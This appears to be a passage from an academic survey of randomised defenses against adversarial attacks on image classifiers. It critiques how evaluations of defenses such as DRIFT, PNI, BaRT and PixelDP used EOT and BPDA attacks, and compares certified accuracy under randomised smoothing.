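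*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) places one of four small filters, chosen at random, in front of an image classifier. Each filter adds a learned correction to the image. Training makes the gradients through different filters point in different directions, so that averaging them helps an attacker little. The filters consist of ordinary convolutions and ReLUs, so an attacker can differentiate them exactly and doesn't need BPDA.

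Guesmi and Shafique attacked the defense both ways, using EOT each time. With a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet, a ResNet classifier kept 53.8% accuracy when the attacker used the exact gradient of the filters, and 60.2% when the attacker replaced the filters with the identity function on the backward pass. The approximation also weakened the attack on the other three classifiers, by 3 to 9 percentage points. In their discussion they cite 60.2% as evidence of robustness, but an evaluator should use the result of the stronger attack.

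### Why calibrated noise survives averaging

The attacker can estimate the expected score as accurately as they like by increasing m. This does not change the expected score, which the certificates in the second section bound.

In the second section's example, a label with an expected score of 0.9 kept at least 0.78 under attack when the ratio ΔL/σ was 0.5, but could fall to 0.0001 when the ratio was 5. The proof does not depend on how the attacker finds the change, so the bound holds whether the attacker uses one draw per step, a million draws or the exact gradient. An attack with a few noisy steps might leave the score at 0.88 in both cases, making the two defenses look equally strong. As the evaluator raises m, the calibrated defense's score will stay at or above 0.78, but the other's could fall almost to zero.

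This argument applies to the expected score and the label chosen from it, not to each run. If the score of 0.78 is the probability of the right label on one draw, a defense that uses a single draw will still give a wrong label 22% of the time.

Gao and colleagues' 40.3% success rate against randomised smoothing does not contradict the guarantee, because their attack budget was far outside the certified range. A change of 8/255 to each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image has a 2-norm of about 12, which is 24 times the noise level of 0.5. At that ratio, the worst-case formula gives no guarantee. Most of the targeted attacks still failed, but that shows only how the network performed against those attacks.

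The accuracy that remains after an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might lower it further, and the share of pictures with correct labels and valid certificates is a lower bound. An evaluator can also check the certificates by running EOT within each picture's certified radius. At a confidence level of 99.9%, about one certificate in a thousand may be wrong because of sampling error. If attacks succeed more often than that, the designer has made a mistake, such as using too small a value of Δ.

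### Tests for an evaluator

For a defense without a certificate, everything depends on the quality of the attack. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack is failing because the defense hides the gradient:

- single-step attacks work better than iterative ones;
- black-box attacks work better than white-box ones;
- an attack with no budget limit does not always succeed;
- random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
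- a larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Carlini and colleagues developed these signs into practical tests and added one for randomised defenses. The evaluator draws the noise once, keeps that value for every run, and attacks the resulting deterministic network. An ordinary network without its randomness should fall to PGD almost every time. If the attack fails even then, the attack itself is probably at fault, and averaging will not repair it. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can bring back the randomness gradually and watch the success rate fall. (A network that also had adversarial training may resist the attack with its noise fixed, so this test is less informative there.)

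With the full noise restored, the evaluator should raise m, preferably by large factors, until accuracy stops falling. In the example with a mean of 0.1 standard deviations, going from 5 draws to 10 raises the chance of a correct sign only from 0.59 to 0.62, and the resulting small drop in accuracy is easy to mistake for a plateau. With 100 draws the chance is 0.84. The evaluator should also raise the number of steps, which Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling to check that the attack does not improve. They also stress that an adversarial example should work on fresh noise. Scoring an attack on the same draws that produced it will overstate its success.

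The evaluator should also raise L until accuracy reaches zero, or at least the level of random guessing. No classifier can do better than guessing once the attacker may change each pixel value by 0.5, because that is enough to turn any picture uniform grey. If accuracy levels off well above guessing, as it did for the WCA defense from the third section, the attack is not using its budget.

Black-box attacks provide another check, since a white-box attacker could use any of them and so should do at least as well. Carlini and colleagues caution that attacks which query the model without using gradients do not work well against randomised networks. A transfer attack avoids this problem by creating adversarial examples on a different network, the surrogate, where the defense's noise cannot disturb the search. The evaluator then tries these examples on the defended network. Carlini and colleagues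 recommend a surrogate as similar to the defended network as possible.

A defense can pass the tests for all five signs even when its apparent robustness comes from a disturbed gradient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* with PNI, the method from the third section that learns its noise level. Rakin and colleagues had run the tests on PNI and found none of the signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained 50-layer networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without PNI. The table shows the networks' accuracy under ten-step PGD.

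| Attack budget | No noise | PNI, one draw | PNI, 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

With one draw per step, the noise seemed to add 5 to 10 percentage points of accuracy. With 25 draws, the noisy networks did worse than the networks without noise. All four variants of PNI tested alongside this one also did worse than the noise-free network under the averaged PGD attack. An evaluator therefore needs to know how well the same network does when trained without the noise, because the defended network's accuracy of 62.7% looks respectable on its own.

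### Two recent evaluations

Unlike many designers of randomised defenses, Guesmi and Shafique tested how their results depend on the number of draws. The table gives the accuracy of a vision transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a set of patches, when DRIFT protects it against PGD with EOT.

| Attack budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
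| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At the two larger budgets, increasing the number of draws from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points. Accuracy was still falling at 20 draws, as doubling the draws from 10 to 20 lowered it by about 6 points at both budgets. Yet Guesmi and Shafique specify 5 draws for the BPDA attack in their main comparison. Their main result for this classifier with exact gradients, 56.7% at 4/255, is close to the 5-draw figure in the table.

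Random draws are also an inefficient way to attack this defense. DRIFT chooses among only four filters, so an attacker can compute the gradient through each filter once and take the exact average. This takes four gradients per step, fewer than the weakest attack in the table uses. If the defense chooses each filter with equal probability, five random draws miss at least one filter on 77% of steps, 10 draws on 22%, and 20 draws on about 1%. The missing filters probably account for part of the drop in accuracy between the columns. Guesmi and Shafique did not report an attack with the exact average.

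Their results also leave out the test with fixed randomness. They attacked each filter separately but reported accuracy under these attacks only for the other three filters, where it stayed between 42% and 77%. Without the accuracy on the attacked filter, we cannot tell whether the adversarial examples failed to transfer or were weak to begin with. They also did not raise the budget of the averaged attack far enough to bring accuracy to zero. They tested budgets above 8/255 only with an attacker who ignores the filters, and the classifier kept 58.6% accuracy at 20/255.

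Guesmi and Shafique tried to rule out a hidden gradient by comparing the computed gradient with the measured change in the loss along random directions. The median discrepancy was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they considered small. But the gradient had a median 2-norm of 1.67, so the slope of the loss in a random direction among 150,528 pixel values is typically 1.67/√150,528, or about 0.004. The discrepancy was at least as large as this slope, so the check provides little evidence that the gradient was correct.

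Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report a much higher accuracy for a network built from artificial oscillators in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Each oscillator is a point on a circle, and the picture and neighbouring oscillators pull it in different directions over several steps. The starting positions are random, which makes the network a randomised defense, although the size of this randomness is not tied to an attack budget. Before the usual training with labels, the network learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another. Neither stage uses adversarial examples.

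On CIFAR-10 the network classified 86.8% of clean pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 76.1% under PGD with a budget of 8/255, 100 steps, five restarts and 5 draws per step. It was 76.6% under the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, a standard pair of attacks that adjust their own step sizes, with 20 draws per step. Doubling the PGD steps from 50 to 100 lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, so 100 steps were probably enough. It is less clear whether the number of draws was sufficient, because the results for 5 and 20 draws come from different attacks, and Habibi and colleagues did not vary the number of draws within either attack.

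The transfer attack gives more reason for doubt. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered the oscillator network's accuracy to 70.6%, further than either white-box attack did, which is one of the five warning signs. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks might lower the accuracy further. Without the predictive pretraining, an oscillator network kept 65.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 67.1% under the transfer attack, so the white-box attack was the stronger one, as expected. Pretraining added 11.7 percentage points against the white-box attack but only 3.5 against the transfer attack, so much of its benefit may come from making the gradient harder to follow.

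Habibi and colleagues report that Square Attack, a query-based black-box attack, left accuracy at 81.8%, above the white-box results. This is weak evidence for a randomised network, given Carlini and colleagues' warning about such attacks. A transfer attack from a more similar surrogate would be a better test. Habibi and colleagues trained five copies of their network, so they could have attacked one copy and tested the resulting adversarial examples on another.

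More draws may not settle the matter, because the randomness does not seem to be what stops the attacks. A version of the network with fixed starting positions, trained under slightly different settings, kept 76.8% accuracy. Either the oscillators make the network robust or they obstruct the gradient for a reason other than randomness. One possible cause, described by Athalye and colleagues, is that the gradient can shrink towards zero or grow without limit when a network feeds its output back into the same computation many times. Because the fixed version has no randomness, it could be tested with the standard form of AutoAttack, which is stronger because it adds a targeted attack and two others. Habibi and colleagues used the randomised form instead. They also never raised the budget for each pixel value above 8/255, so they did not establish whether their attacks could bring accuracy to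 zero.

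## What happened to defenses with too little randomness

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defenses accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, and none had a certificate. Their attacks broke six completely and a seventh partially. Three of the six make a random choice at every prediction: which neurons to switch off, how to resize the picture, or which pieces of it to use.

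### Activation pruning

Stochastic activation pruning sets the outputs of randomly chosen neurons to zero in every layer. A neuron's chance of being dropped depends on the size of its output, and the method scales up the remaining outputs to preserve accuracy. Dhillon and co-authors, who proposed the method, reported that heavier pruning lowered accuracy on clean images but increased robustness.

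The pruning defense had been tested only with a single-step gradient attack that used one random draw. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged the gradient over 10 draws at each one. They also had to fix exploding gradients, which occurred because the backward pass divided by numbers very close to zero. On CIFAR-10, their attack lowered accuracy to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031 (about 8/255). Different levels of pruning gave similar results.

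They also applied a stricter test, in which an attack succeeds only if the network mislabels the picture ten times out of ten. An adversarial example that works on 90% of draws would pass this test only 35% of the time. Even under this test, accuracy at the larger budget stayed below 10%.

### Random resizing and padding

The defense by Xie and co-authors enlarges a 299 by 299 pixel picture to a random size of up to 330 by 330 and places it at a random position inside a black frame of 331 by 331. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. Xie and co-authors attacked the defense by optimising against a small, fixed set of these combinations. Their strongest attack left an Inception-v3 network with 32.8% accuracy on pictures it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible".

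An attacker can sample from the set instead of using all of it. Athalye and colleagues drew 30 new combinations at each step, which reduced accuracy to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031. Their targeted attack succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet pictures, even when success required ten errors out of ten. They concluded that the original attack had overfitted to its fixed set of combinations, so its adversarial examples worked on those combinations but not on new ones.

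### Crops and quilting

Guo and co-authors tried five ways of transforming a picture before classifying it. JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of brightness levels involve no randomness. The other three do:

- Cropping takes random pieces of the picture, classifies each one and holds a vote.
- Total variance minimisation drops random pixels and fills the gaps with a smooth reconstruction.
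- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images.

Guo and co-authors found that the best versions kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet under the strongest attack they tried. They did not manage a successful white-box attack, and they attributed much of the robustness to the attacker not knowing the random draws.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the cropping defense with EOT alone. For total variance minimisation and quilting they also needed BPDA, because neither has a usable gradient. Their targeted attacks succeeded every time and lowered the accuracy of the strongest defense to 0%. They describe their budget as the smallest that Guo and co-authors considered, but give it as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per pixel value in one place and 0.005 in another. The second figure fits the original paper better, since Guo and co-authors used changes of about 1% of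 the picture's norm. Guo and co-authors suggested to Athalye and colleagues that quilting might be stronger against an attacker who does not know the exact quilting process.

In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) also broke the cropping defense, independently, along with two defenses that add random values to the pixels. They used white-box attacks with BPDA and EOT. When they increased the randomness, the attacks needed more steps or larger changes to the picture. They suggest that such defenses might be safe in applications where the attacker has to work in real time. Athalye and colleagues reject limits on computing power as a basis for claiming robustness. In their view, a defense is not more robust just because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

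### Mixup inference

Mixup inference, a 2020 defense by Pang and co-authors, blends the input with other pictures and averages the network's scores over 15 blends. Each blend is 0.6 times the input plus 0.4 times a randomly chosen picture. In the version discussed here, that picture is one the network labels differently from the input. Pang and co-authors argued that blending shrinks the attacker's change to 0.6 of its size, and that the large shift towards another picture disrupts what remains.

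Without mixup inference, the adversarially trained network had 42.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at a budget of 8/255. With mixup inference, accuracy was 63.4% against an attacker who ignored the defense and about 57% against one who accounted for it. The second attacker ran PGD to completion several times and averaged the resulting adversarial examples.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, objected that averaging failed attacks is unlikely to produce a good one. They put the blending inside PGD, so that every step followed the gradient of the averaged scores for 15 fresh blends. After 50 steps, accuracy was 43.9%. The apparent gain fell from more than 14 percentage points to 1.4, and they expected more steps or repetitions to reduce it further.

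The blending adds a lot of noise to each pixel value, but this noise mostly raises or lowers neighbouring pixels together, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. If pixel values vary between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.25, the added picture contributes noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value, while an attack of 8/255 contributes only 0.019 after the scaling by 0.6.

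Suppose that two neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.14 along the direction in which both values rise, so an attack that raises both shifts the blend by 0.19 standard deviations. The noise is only 0.022 along the direction in which one rises and the other falls, so an attack with the same budget shifts the blend by 1.2 standard deviations. Over 100 independent pairs, shifts in this second direction combine to 12 standard deviations. The example shows how noise can be large at every pixel but small in the direction of the attack, though Tramèr and colleagues did not measure the noise in this way.

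### The Barrage of Random Transforms

In 2019, Edward Raff and co-authors responded to earlier failures with far more randomness. Their Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies a random selection of image transformations, in random order and with random settings. The transformations include noise, blurring, colour changes, cropping and JPEG compression. On ImageNet, they reported accuracy under attack 24 times that of adversarial training.

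Some of the transformations have no useful gradient, so Raff and co-authors used BPDA, training a small neural network to imitate each transformation and taking the gradient through the imitation. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, suspected that the imitations were poor. The original code was not public, so they built their own BaRT for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They ran the same attack (PGD with EOT, 40 steps and a budget of 16/255) with different gradients.

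| Gradient used by the attacker | Accuracy, 26 transformations | Accuracy, the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Learned imitation for most transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity function for all transformations | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradient wherever one exists | 25.2% | 26.1% |

Most of the transformations had an exact gradient, and using it cut accuracy by more than half. Attacking with the learned imitations worked less well than ignoring the transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues point to several likely causes. Each imitation network could move information by at most 11 pixels, whereas cropping and rescaling a 224-by-224-pixel picture can move it much further. The imitations had also learned from untouched pictures, but during an attack most of them received pictures that other transformations had already altered. Finally, the attacker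 multiplies the gradients of successive transformations, so one bad imitation can make the whole product inaccurate.

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defense of this type. They kept only differentiable transformations and used an automatic search to choose settings that maximised accuracy under attack. Standard PGD with EOT left this tuned defense with 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette, and their own attack left it with 6.3%. The new attack differs from the standard one in three ways:

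- It averages the network's outputs before computing the loss, and uses a loss equal to the highest wrong score minus the right one.
- It halves the gradient that passes through the main branches of the network, so that the skip connections count for more.
- It moves the picture according to a running average of past gradients, with several averaging periods at once.

The running average alone lowered accuracy to 23%, while the other two changes together lowered it only to 51%. Even with all three, the attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off. The random transformations made the gradient very noisy, and this noise accounted for most of the apparent robustness.

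On CIFAR-10 the tuned defense did better, keeping 29.9% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, whereas an ordinary network kept 0%. Adversarial training without randomness kept 45.3%.

### Attacks without averaging

The table lists the results for each of the five defenses that Gao and colleagues re-attacked with one draw per step, and for the random-rotation test from the previous section.

| Defense | Gradients with averaging | Success | Gradients without averaging | Success |
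|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing and padding (Xie) | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Activation pruning (Dhillon) | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Random cropping (Guo) | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| k-winners-take-all (Xiao) | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detection by noise (Roth) | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |
| Random rotation | 50 | 100% | 50 | 100% |

Gao and colleagues broke the defenses in the first two rows without changing the step size. Against resizing and padding, the step size was 0.1, which is larger than the whole range that the budget allows a pixel value. If the attack used only the sign of the gradient, as in their formula for PGD, each step would have moved every value to one end of its range and erased the effect of earlier steps. The attack would then have succeeded without the averaging that many small steps provide. The attack on activation pruning did have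 some averaging, because it used Adam, an optimiser that keeps a running average of recent gradients.

The cropping result does not cover quilting. According to the *Appendix* to the paper, the defense votes over 30 crops, each 90 by 90 pixels, from a 299 by 299 picture. The attacker worked on one random crop at a time, with steps a hundred times smaller than in the original attack. A pixel in the middle of the picture falls inside about 18% of crops, so it received roughly 180 updates over 1,000 steps. The attack was limited to a root-mean-square change of 0.05, the larger of the two figures that Athalye and colleagues give.

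The fourth and fifth rows are weaker evidence about randomised defenses because the k-winners-take-all network of Xiao and co-authors is not random. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and zeroes the rest, so its scores jump erratically as the picture changes. Tramèr and colleagues defeated it by adding noise to the picture themselves and averaging the gradients. The figure of 100,000 gradients is also only a rough value for their attack, which used between 100 and 20,000 noise draws per step.

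Roth and co-authors built a detector that compares the network's scores on a picture with its scores on noisy copies. Against this detector, the attack without averaging used as many gradients as the original attack and did slightly worse. The attacker's objective mattered more than the averaging. Roth's team had already tried PGD with EOT, with little success, because PGD produces adversarial examples on which the network is unusually confident, and the detector can detect this. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the scores match those of an ordinary picture from another class. Without averaging, this attack always changed the label, and the detector caught at most 17% of the altered pictures. With EOT, it caught none.

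Averaging was more useful against ME-Net, another defense that Tramèr and colleagues tested. ME-Net deletes a random part of the pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest. On CIFAR-10, PGD with BPDA reduced accuracy to 35% with one draw per step and to 15% with 40 draws per step. With adversarial training added to the defense, the figures were 50% and 32%. However, the averaged attack used many more gradients in total, and Tramèr and colleagues did not report a one-draw attack with a smaller step size. Tuning like Gao and colleagues' might remove some of the difference.

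Much of ME-Net's remaining robustness did not come from the random deletion. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the deletion and attacked the trained network alone, they could not lower accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged pictures had apparently made the network itself a little more robust.

### Testing PixelDP's diagnosis

Lécuyer and colleagues attribute the failure of activation pruning and random resizing to noise that was too small for the sensitivity of the computation before it. They cite a 2017 paper for the attacks instead of the 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, even though both defenses appeared at a 2018 conference.

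In their 2018 paper, Athalye and colleagues blame the failures on the original evaluations, which followed gradients from a single draw or a fixed set of draws. This explains why the defenses had looked strong, but not why the network gave wrong answers once someone attacked it properly. The diagnosis by Lécuyer and colleagues is meant to explain those wrong answers.

The results of Gao and colleagues support the idea that these defenses had too little randomness, but neither they nor the other studies in this section measured sensitivity. Their experiment tests how much the gradient varies between draws, which is different from ΔL/σ. If the score is linear and Gaussian noise is added to the picture, the gradient is the same on every draw, so averaging over thirty draws helps the attacker no more than using one, whatever the value of ΔL/σ.

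Sensitivity is also hard to apply to the two defenses. Pruning multiplies a neuron's output by a random factor instead of adding a random number. Suppose it doubles an output v with probability 0.5 and otherwise sets it to zero. The result has mean v and standard deviation v, so the noise grows with the signal. Multiplying the layer by 100 also multiplies the noise by 100, so the rescaling trick from the second section does not work here. Resizing moves the pixels to new places and adds no noise.

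A more general version of the diagnosis is to measure how much the distribution of possible outputs for the clean picture overlaps with the distribution for the attacked one. The total variation distance from the second section measures this for any kind of randomness, and the attack results give a lower limit for it. If a network gives the right label on 95% of draws for the clean picture and on none for the attacked picture, the total variation distance is at least 0.95, because later layers cannot increase it. The adversarial examples against resizing and padding produced about 10,000 wrong answers in 10,000 runs, so the two distributions must have had almost no overlap for pictures that the defended network normally classified correctly.

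The diagnosis is right in this form, but it would be right about any randomised defense that an attacker defeats so thoroughly. Lécuyer and colleagues add a remedy, which is to use more noise in proportion to the sensitivity. Increasing the existing randomness alone would not have given these two defenses a guarantee.

If an attacker raises an output of 1 to 1.1, pruning turns the clean output into 0 or 2 and the attacked output into 0 or 2.2. The two distributions share only the value 0, so their total variation distance is 0.5, and it would be the same if the attacker had raised the output to only 1.001. If the attacker changes twenty such outputs, the clean and attacked results match only when pruning drops all twenty, which happens about once in a million draws. Heavier pruning helps little until it removes nearly everything. With Gaussian noise, by contrast, a small enough shift always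 leaves the two distributions almost identical.

For resizing and padding, the overlap can be zero from the start. Enlarging a picture doesn't have to lose any information, and the black frame shows the randomly chosen size and position. A network could in principle find the frame, crop it away, shrink the picture to its original size and recover exactly what the attacker supplied. This would still be true if the defense had 12 billion possible combinations of size and position instead of 12,528.

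As with Gaussian noise, a defense that loses its guarantee does not necessarily fail. The evidence is mixed on whether a moderate increase in randomness would have protected real networks. Sharad and colleagues found that more randomness made attacks harder but did not stop them. BaRT greatly increased the number of possible transformations, and some of them create overlap by adding noise or discarding detail. An attacker with exact gradients still lowered its accuracy from 88.1% to 25.2%.

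An evaluator could directly test whether the random step hides the difference between a picture and its adversarial version by recording the values just after that step over many draws for each, then training a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier is right 99% of the time on new draws, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.98.

### Randomness without a principle

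After examining a defense for speech recognition, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adding randomness rarely helps a defense unless it is done in a principled way. The defense is a detector that transcribes a recording, then only the first part of it, and raises an alarm if the two texts do not match. In its hardest version, it picks the length of this part at random, between 20% and 80% of the recording.

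The attack required the texts to agree at 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording's length, and the resulting recordings also passed at the lengths in between. Tramèr and colleagues got the text they wanted and fooled the detector every time. They needed a median change of 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for a system with no detector.

One audio detector is limited evidence for a general rule, but the lesson also fits their results on mixup inference, and later work mostly supports it. Gao and colleagues and Sitawarin and colleagues reached similar conclusions for random transformations of pictures, and the re-evaluation of PNI in the previous section supports a similar conclusion for noise inside the network. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a summary for a wider audience, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues write that they found no evidence that random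 pre-processing works against white-box attackers. They make an exception only for randomised smoothing, because it can certify predictions.

The tuned defense of Sitawarin and colleagues is a partial counterexample, since it kept 29.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their best attack. But combining it with adversarial training raised accuracy only to 41.3%, below the 45.3% of adversarial training alone. Similarly, ME-Net combined with adversarial training kept 32%, while adversarial training alone kept over 40%. In both cases, the randomness probably weakened the attacks used in training, so the network learned to resist only weak ones.

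Tramèr and colleagues do not define a principled use of randomness. Calibrated noise is one candidate, but random cropping shows that whether a use of randomness is principled depends on the attacker as well as the defense. If the attacker can change every pixel slightly, every crop contains part of the attack. A different attacker might be able to change only one 20×20-pixel square, but in any way, as with a sticker on a road sign. A random 90×90 crop of a 299×299 picture touches that square at most 27% of the time. The other crops are unchanged, so a label that wins 90% of the votes on the clean picture keeps at least 63%. Gao and colleagues list a certified defense against such patches, built on random cropping, among the more promising uses of randomness.

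## What enough noise costs, and where it is out of reach

Calibrated noise protects a prediction only if the network can still recognise the picture through the noise. The noise therefore reduces accuracy, and the reduction grows with the attack budget.

### PixelDP's accuracy at each noise level

Lécuyer and colleagues built networks for several attack budgets in the 2-norm. They fixed ε at 1 and δ at 0.05, so the Gaussian rule from the second section sets σ at about 2.5 times L when Δ is 1. The table gives their accuracy on clean pictures.

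| Attack budget and noise | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 77.5% | 95.5% | 78.6% | 96.3% | 99.2% |
| L = 0.03 (σ = 0.08) | not reported | 93.3% | 73.4% | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| L = 0.1 (σ = 0.25) | 68.3% | 87.0% | 62.4% | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| L = 0.3 (σ = 0.76) | 57.7% | 70.9% | 44.3% | 79.6% | 98.2% |
| L = 1 (σ = 2.5) | 37.7% | 44.3% | 22.1% | 28.2% | 11% |

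(The running text of the paper gives 37.7% for CIFAR-10 at L = 1, which is the ImageNet figure.) At L = 0.1 the defense lowers accuracy by about 9 percentage points on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network that Lécuyer and colleagues used for comparison had 87.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, so at L = 0.1 noise and adversarial training reduce clean accuracy by about the same amount. The loss depends heavily on the task. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, accuracy falls by only one point at L = 0.3, but at L = 1 the network does little better than guessing.

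More noise lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. On CIFAR-10, the network built for L = 0.03 had the highest certified accuracy up to a radius of 0.03, the L = 0.1 network had the highest from there to 0.14, and the L = 0.3 network had the highest beyond that. On ImageNet, the L = 0.1 network had a certified accuracy of 59% at radius 0.09, and the L = 0.3 network had 40% at radius 0.2.

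Part of this loss of accuracy comes from the loose proof. With σ = 0.25, the exact certificate of Cohen and colleagues covers attacks of size 0.32 for a label with an expected score of 0.9. The L = 0.1 network therefore had enough noise to certify such predictions at 0.3, and the defender did not need to accept the lower accuracy in the L = 0.3 row to protect them.

Lécuyer and colleagues also attacked 1,000 pictures with the Carlini–Wagner attack, averaging the gradient over 20 noise draws at each step. Under attacks of size 0.5 on ImageNet, the undefended network's accuracy fell to 11%, while the L = 0.1 network's stayed above 60%. Under attacks of size 1.5, accuracy was 0% for the undefended network, 30% for the L = 0.1 network and over 39% for the L = 0.3 network. The L = 0.1 network was therefore about 50 points more accurate than the undefended network under attacks of size 0.5, though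 it was 9 points less accurate on clean pictures.

No proof guarantees this gain. PixelDP's certificates reach only 0.14 at this noise level, and the exact certificate reaches 0.5 only for labels with an expected score above 0.976. A stronger attack might also lower the 60%. The attack used here ran for 100 gradient steps in each of nine rounds, whereas Sitawarin and colleagues' attack on random transformations needed more than a thousand steps to level off.

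Noise has a different effect in applications that can leave doubtful pictures to a person. On CIFAR-10, Lécuyer and colleagues considered only predictions with a certificate of at least 0.05. The network gave such a prediction for over 60% of the pictures, and 93.9% of these predictions were correct. Under attacks of size up to 1.1, they were correct more often than the adversarially trained network's predictions, by up to 10 percentage points.

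Noise also adds computing time. It made each training step at most 1.5% slower, while adversarial training has to run an attack inside every step. Prediction is slower because it needs many draws of noise. One draw took 0.01 seconds per picture, 25 draws took three times as long, and the 300 draws that a certificate typically needed took 0.42 seconds.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Later work has greatly increased how much robustness can be certified with a given amount of noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports certified accuracies for classifiers that first clean the noisy picture with a diffusion model. The radii in the table are in the 2-norm, and the column for radius 0 gives accuracy on clean pictures.

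| Dataset | σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

The zeros come from sampling. With 10,000 draws and 99.9% confidence, no certificate can exceed about 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25.

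On CIFAR-10, PixelDP also had about 87% clean accuracy with noise of 0.25, but none of its certificates could reach a radius of 0.5. The newer classifier certifies 57% of the pictures at that radius. But raising the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1 still cuts clean accuracy from 86.6% to 48.0%.

Sun and colleagues try to soften this choice by picking σ separately for each picture. Súkeník and colleagues showed that the usual certificate fails if an attacker can influence σ, so Sun and colleagues also make the choice of σ robust. A first smoothed network selects σ from a short list and certifies a radius within which no change to the picture alters that selection. A second smoothed network then classifies the picture with that σ and returns its own radius. Within the smaller of the two radii, σ does not change, so the ordinary certificate applies. Either step can fail through sampling error, so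 the designer adds the two failure probabilities.

The adaptive method certifies small and large radii with one system and adds about 60% to the computing time. On ImageNet its certified accuracy was 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0, 33.6% at 1.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. It beat an earlier method with variable noise at the first three radii, but one of the two fixed noise levels did better than the adaptive method at every radius in the table. A designer who knows the attack budget in advance is therefore better off with a fixed σ on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the adaptive method beat all three fixed levels at large radii, though its accuracy there was low. At radius 2.0, for example, it certified 6.7% of the pictures, compared with 4.9% for the best fixed level.

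Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, report higher figures. They train the classifier on pictures for which the denoising model has badly misjudged the noise. On ImageNet they certify 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 56% at 1.5, compared with 68%, 59% and 49% when the classifier trains on ordinary denoised pictures. They tested only 100 pictures, so each figure has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, and the true improvements could be much smaller or larger than the 5 to 7 points reported.

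Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 62.8% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at radius 1.0. They list 43% and 22% for the original method of Cohen and colleagues. Most of the recent progress is at the larger radius. A 2019 method that trains the smoothed classifier on adversarial examples already reached 63.4% at radius 0.5, but only 39.6% at radius 1.0.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports far higher figures for attacks measured in the 1-norm: 84.3% at radius 0.5 and 76.1% at radius 3 on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. These figures should not be ranked with those above, because a change with a 1-norm of 0.5 has a 2-norm of at most 0.5 and usually much less, so a 1-norm certificate covers fewer attacks than a 2-norm certificate of the same radius. The method also replaces the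 network with a linear approximation around each picture and calculates the effect of the noise on that approximation. This proves something about the real network only if the calculation also bounds the approximation's error.

### Networks that learn to ignore the noise

A network trained on clean pictures usually fails on noisy ones, so designers fine-tune it on pictures with the defense's noise added. Gao and colleagues argue that for random pre-processing this step undoes the protection. Fine-tuning teaches the network to give the same answer whatever the random draw, a property they call invariance. A perfectly invariant network would return the same label with the noise as without it, on attacked pictures as well as clean ones.

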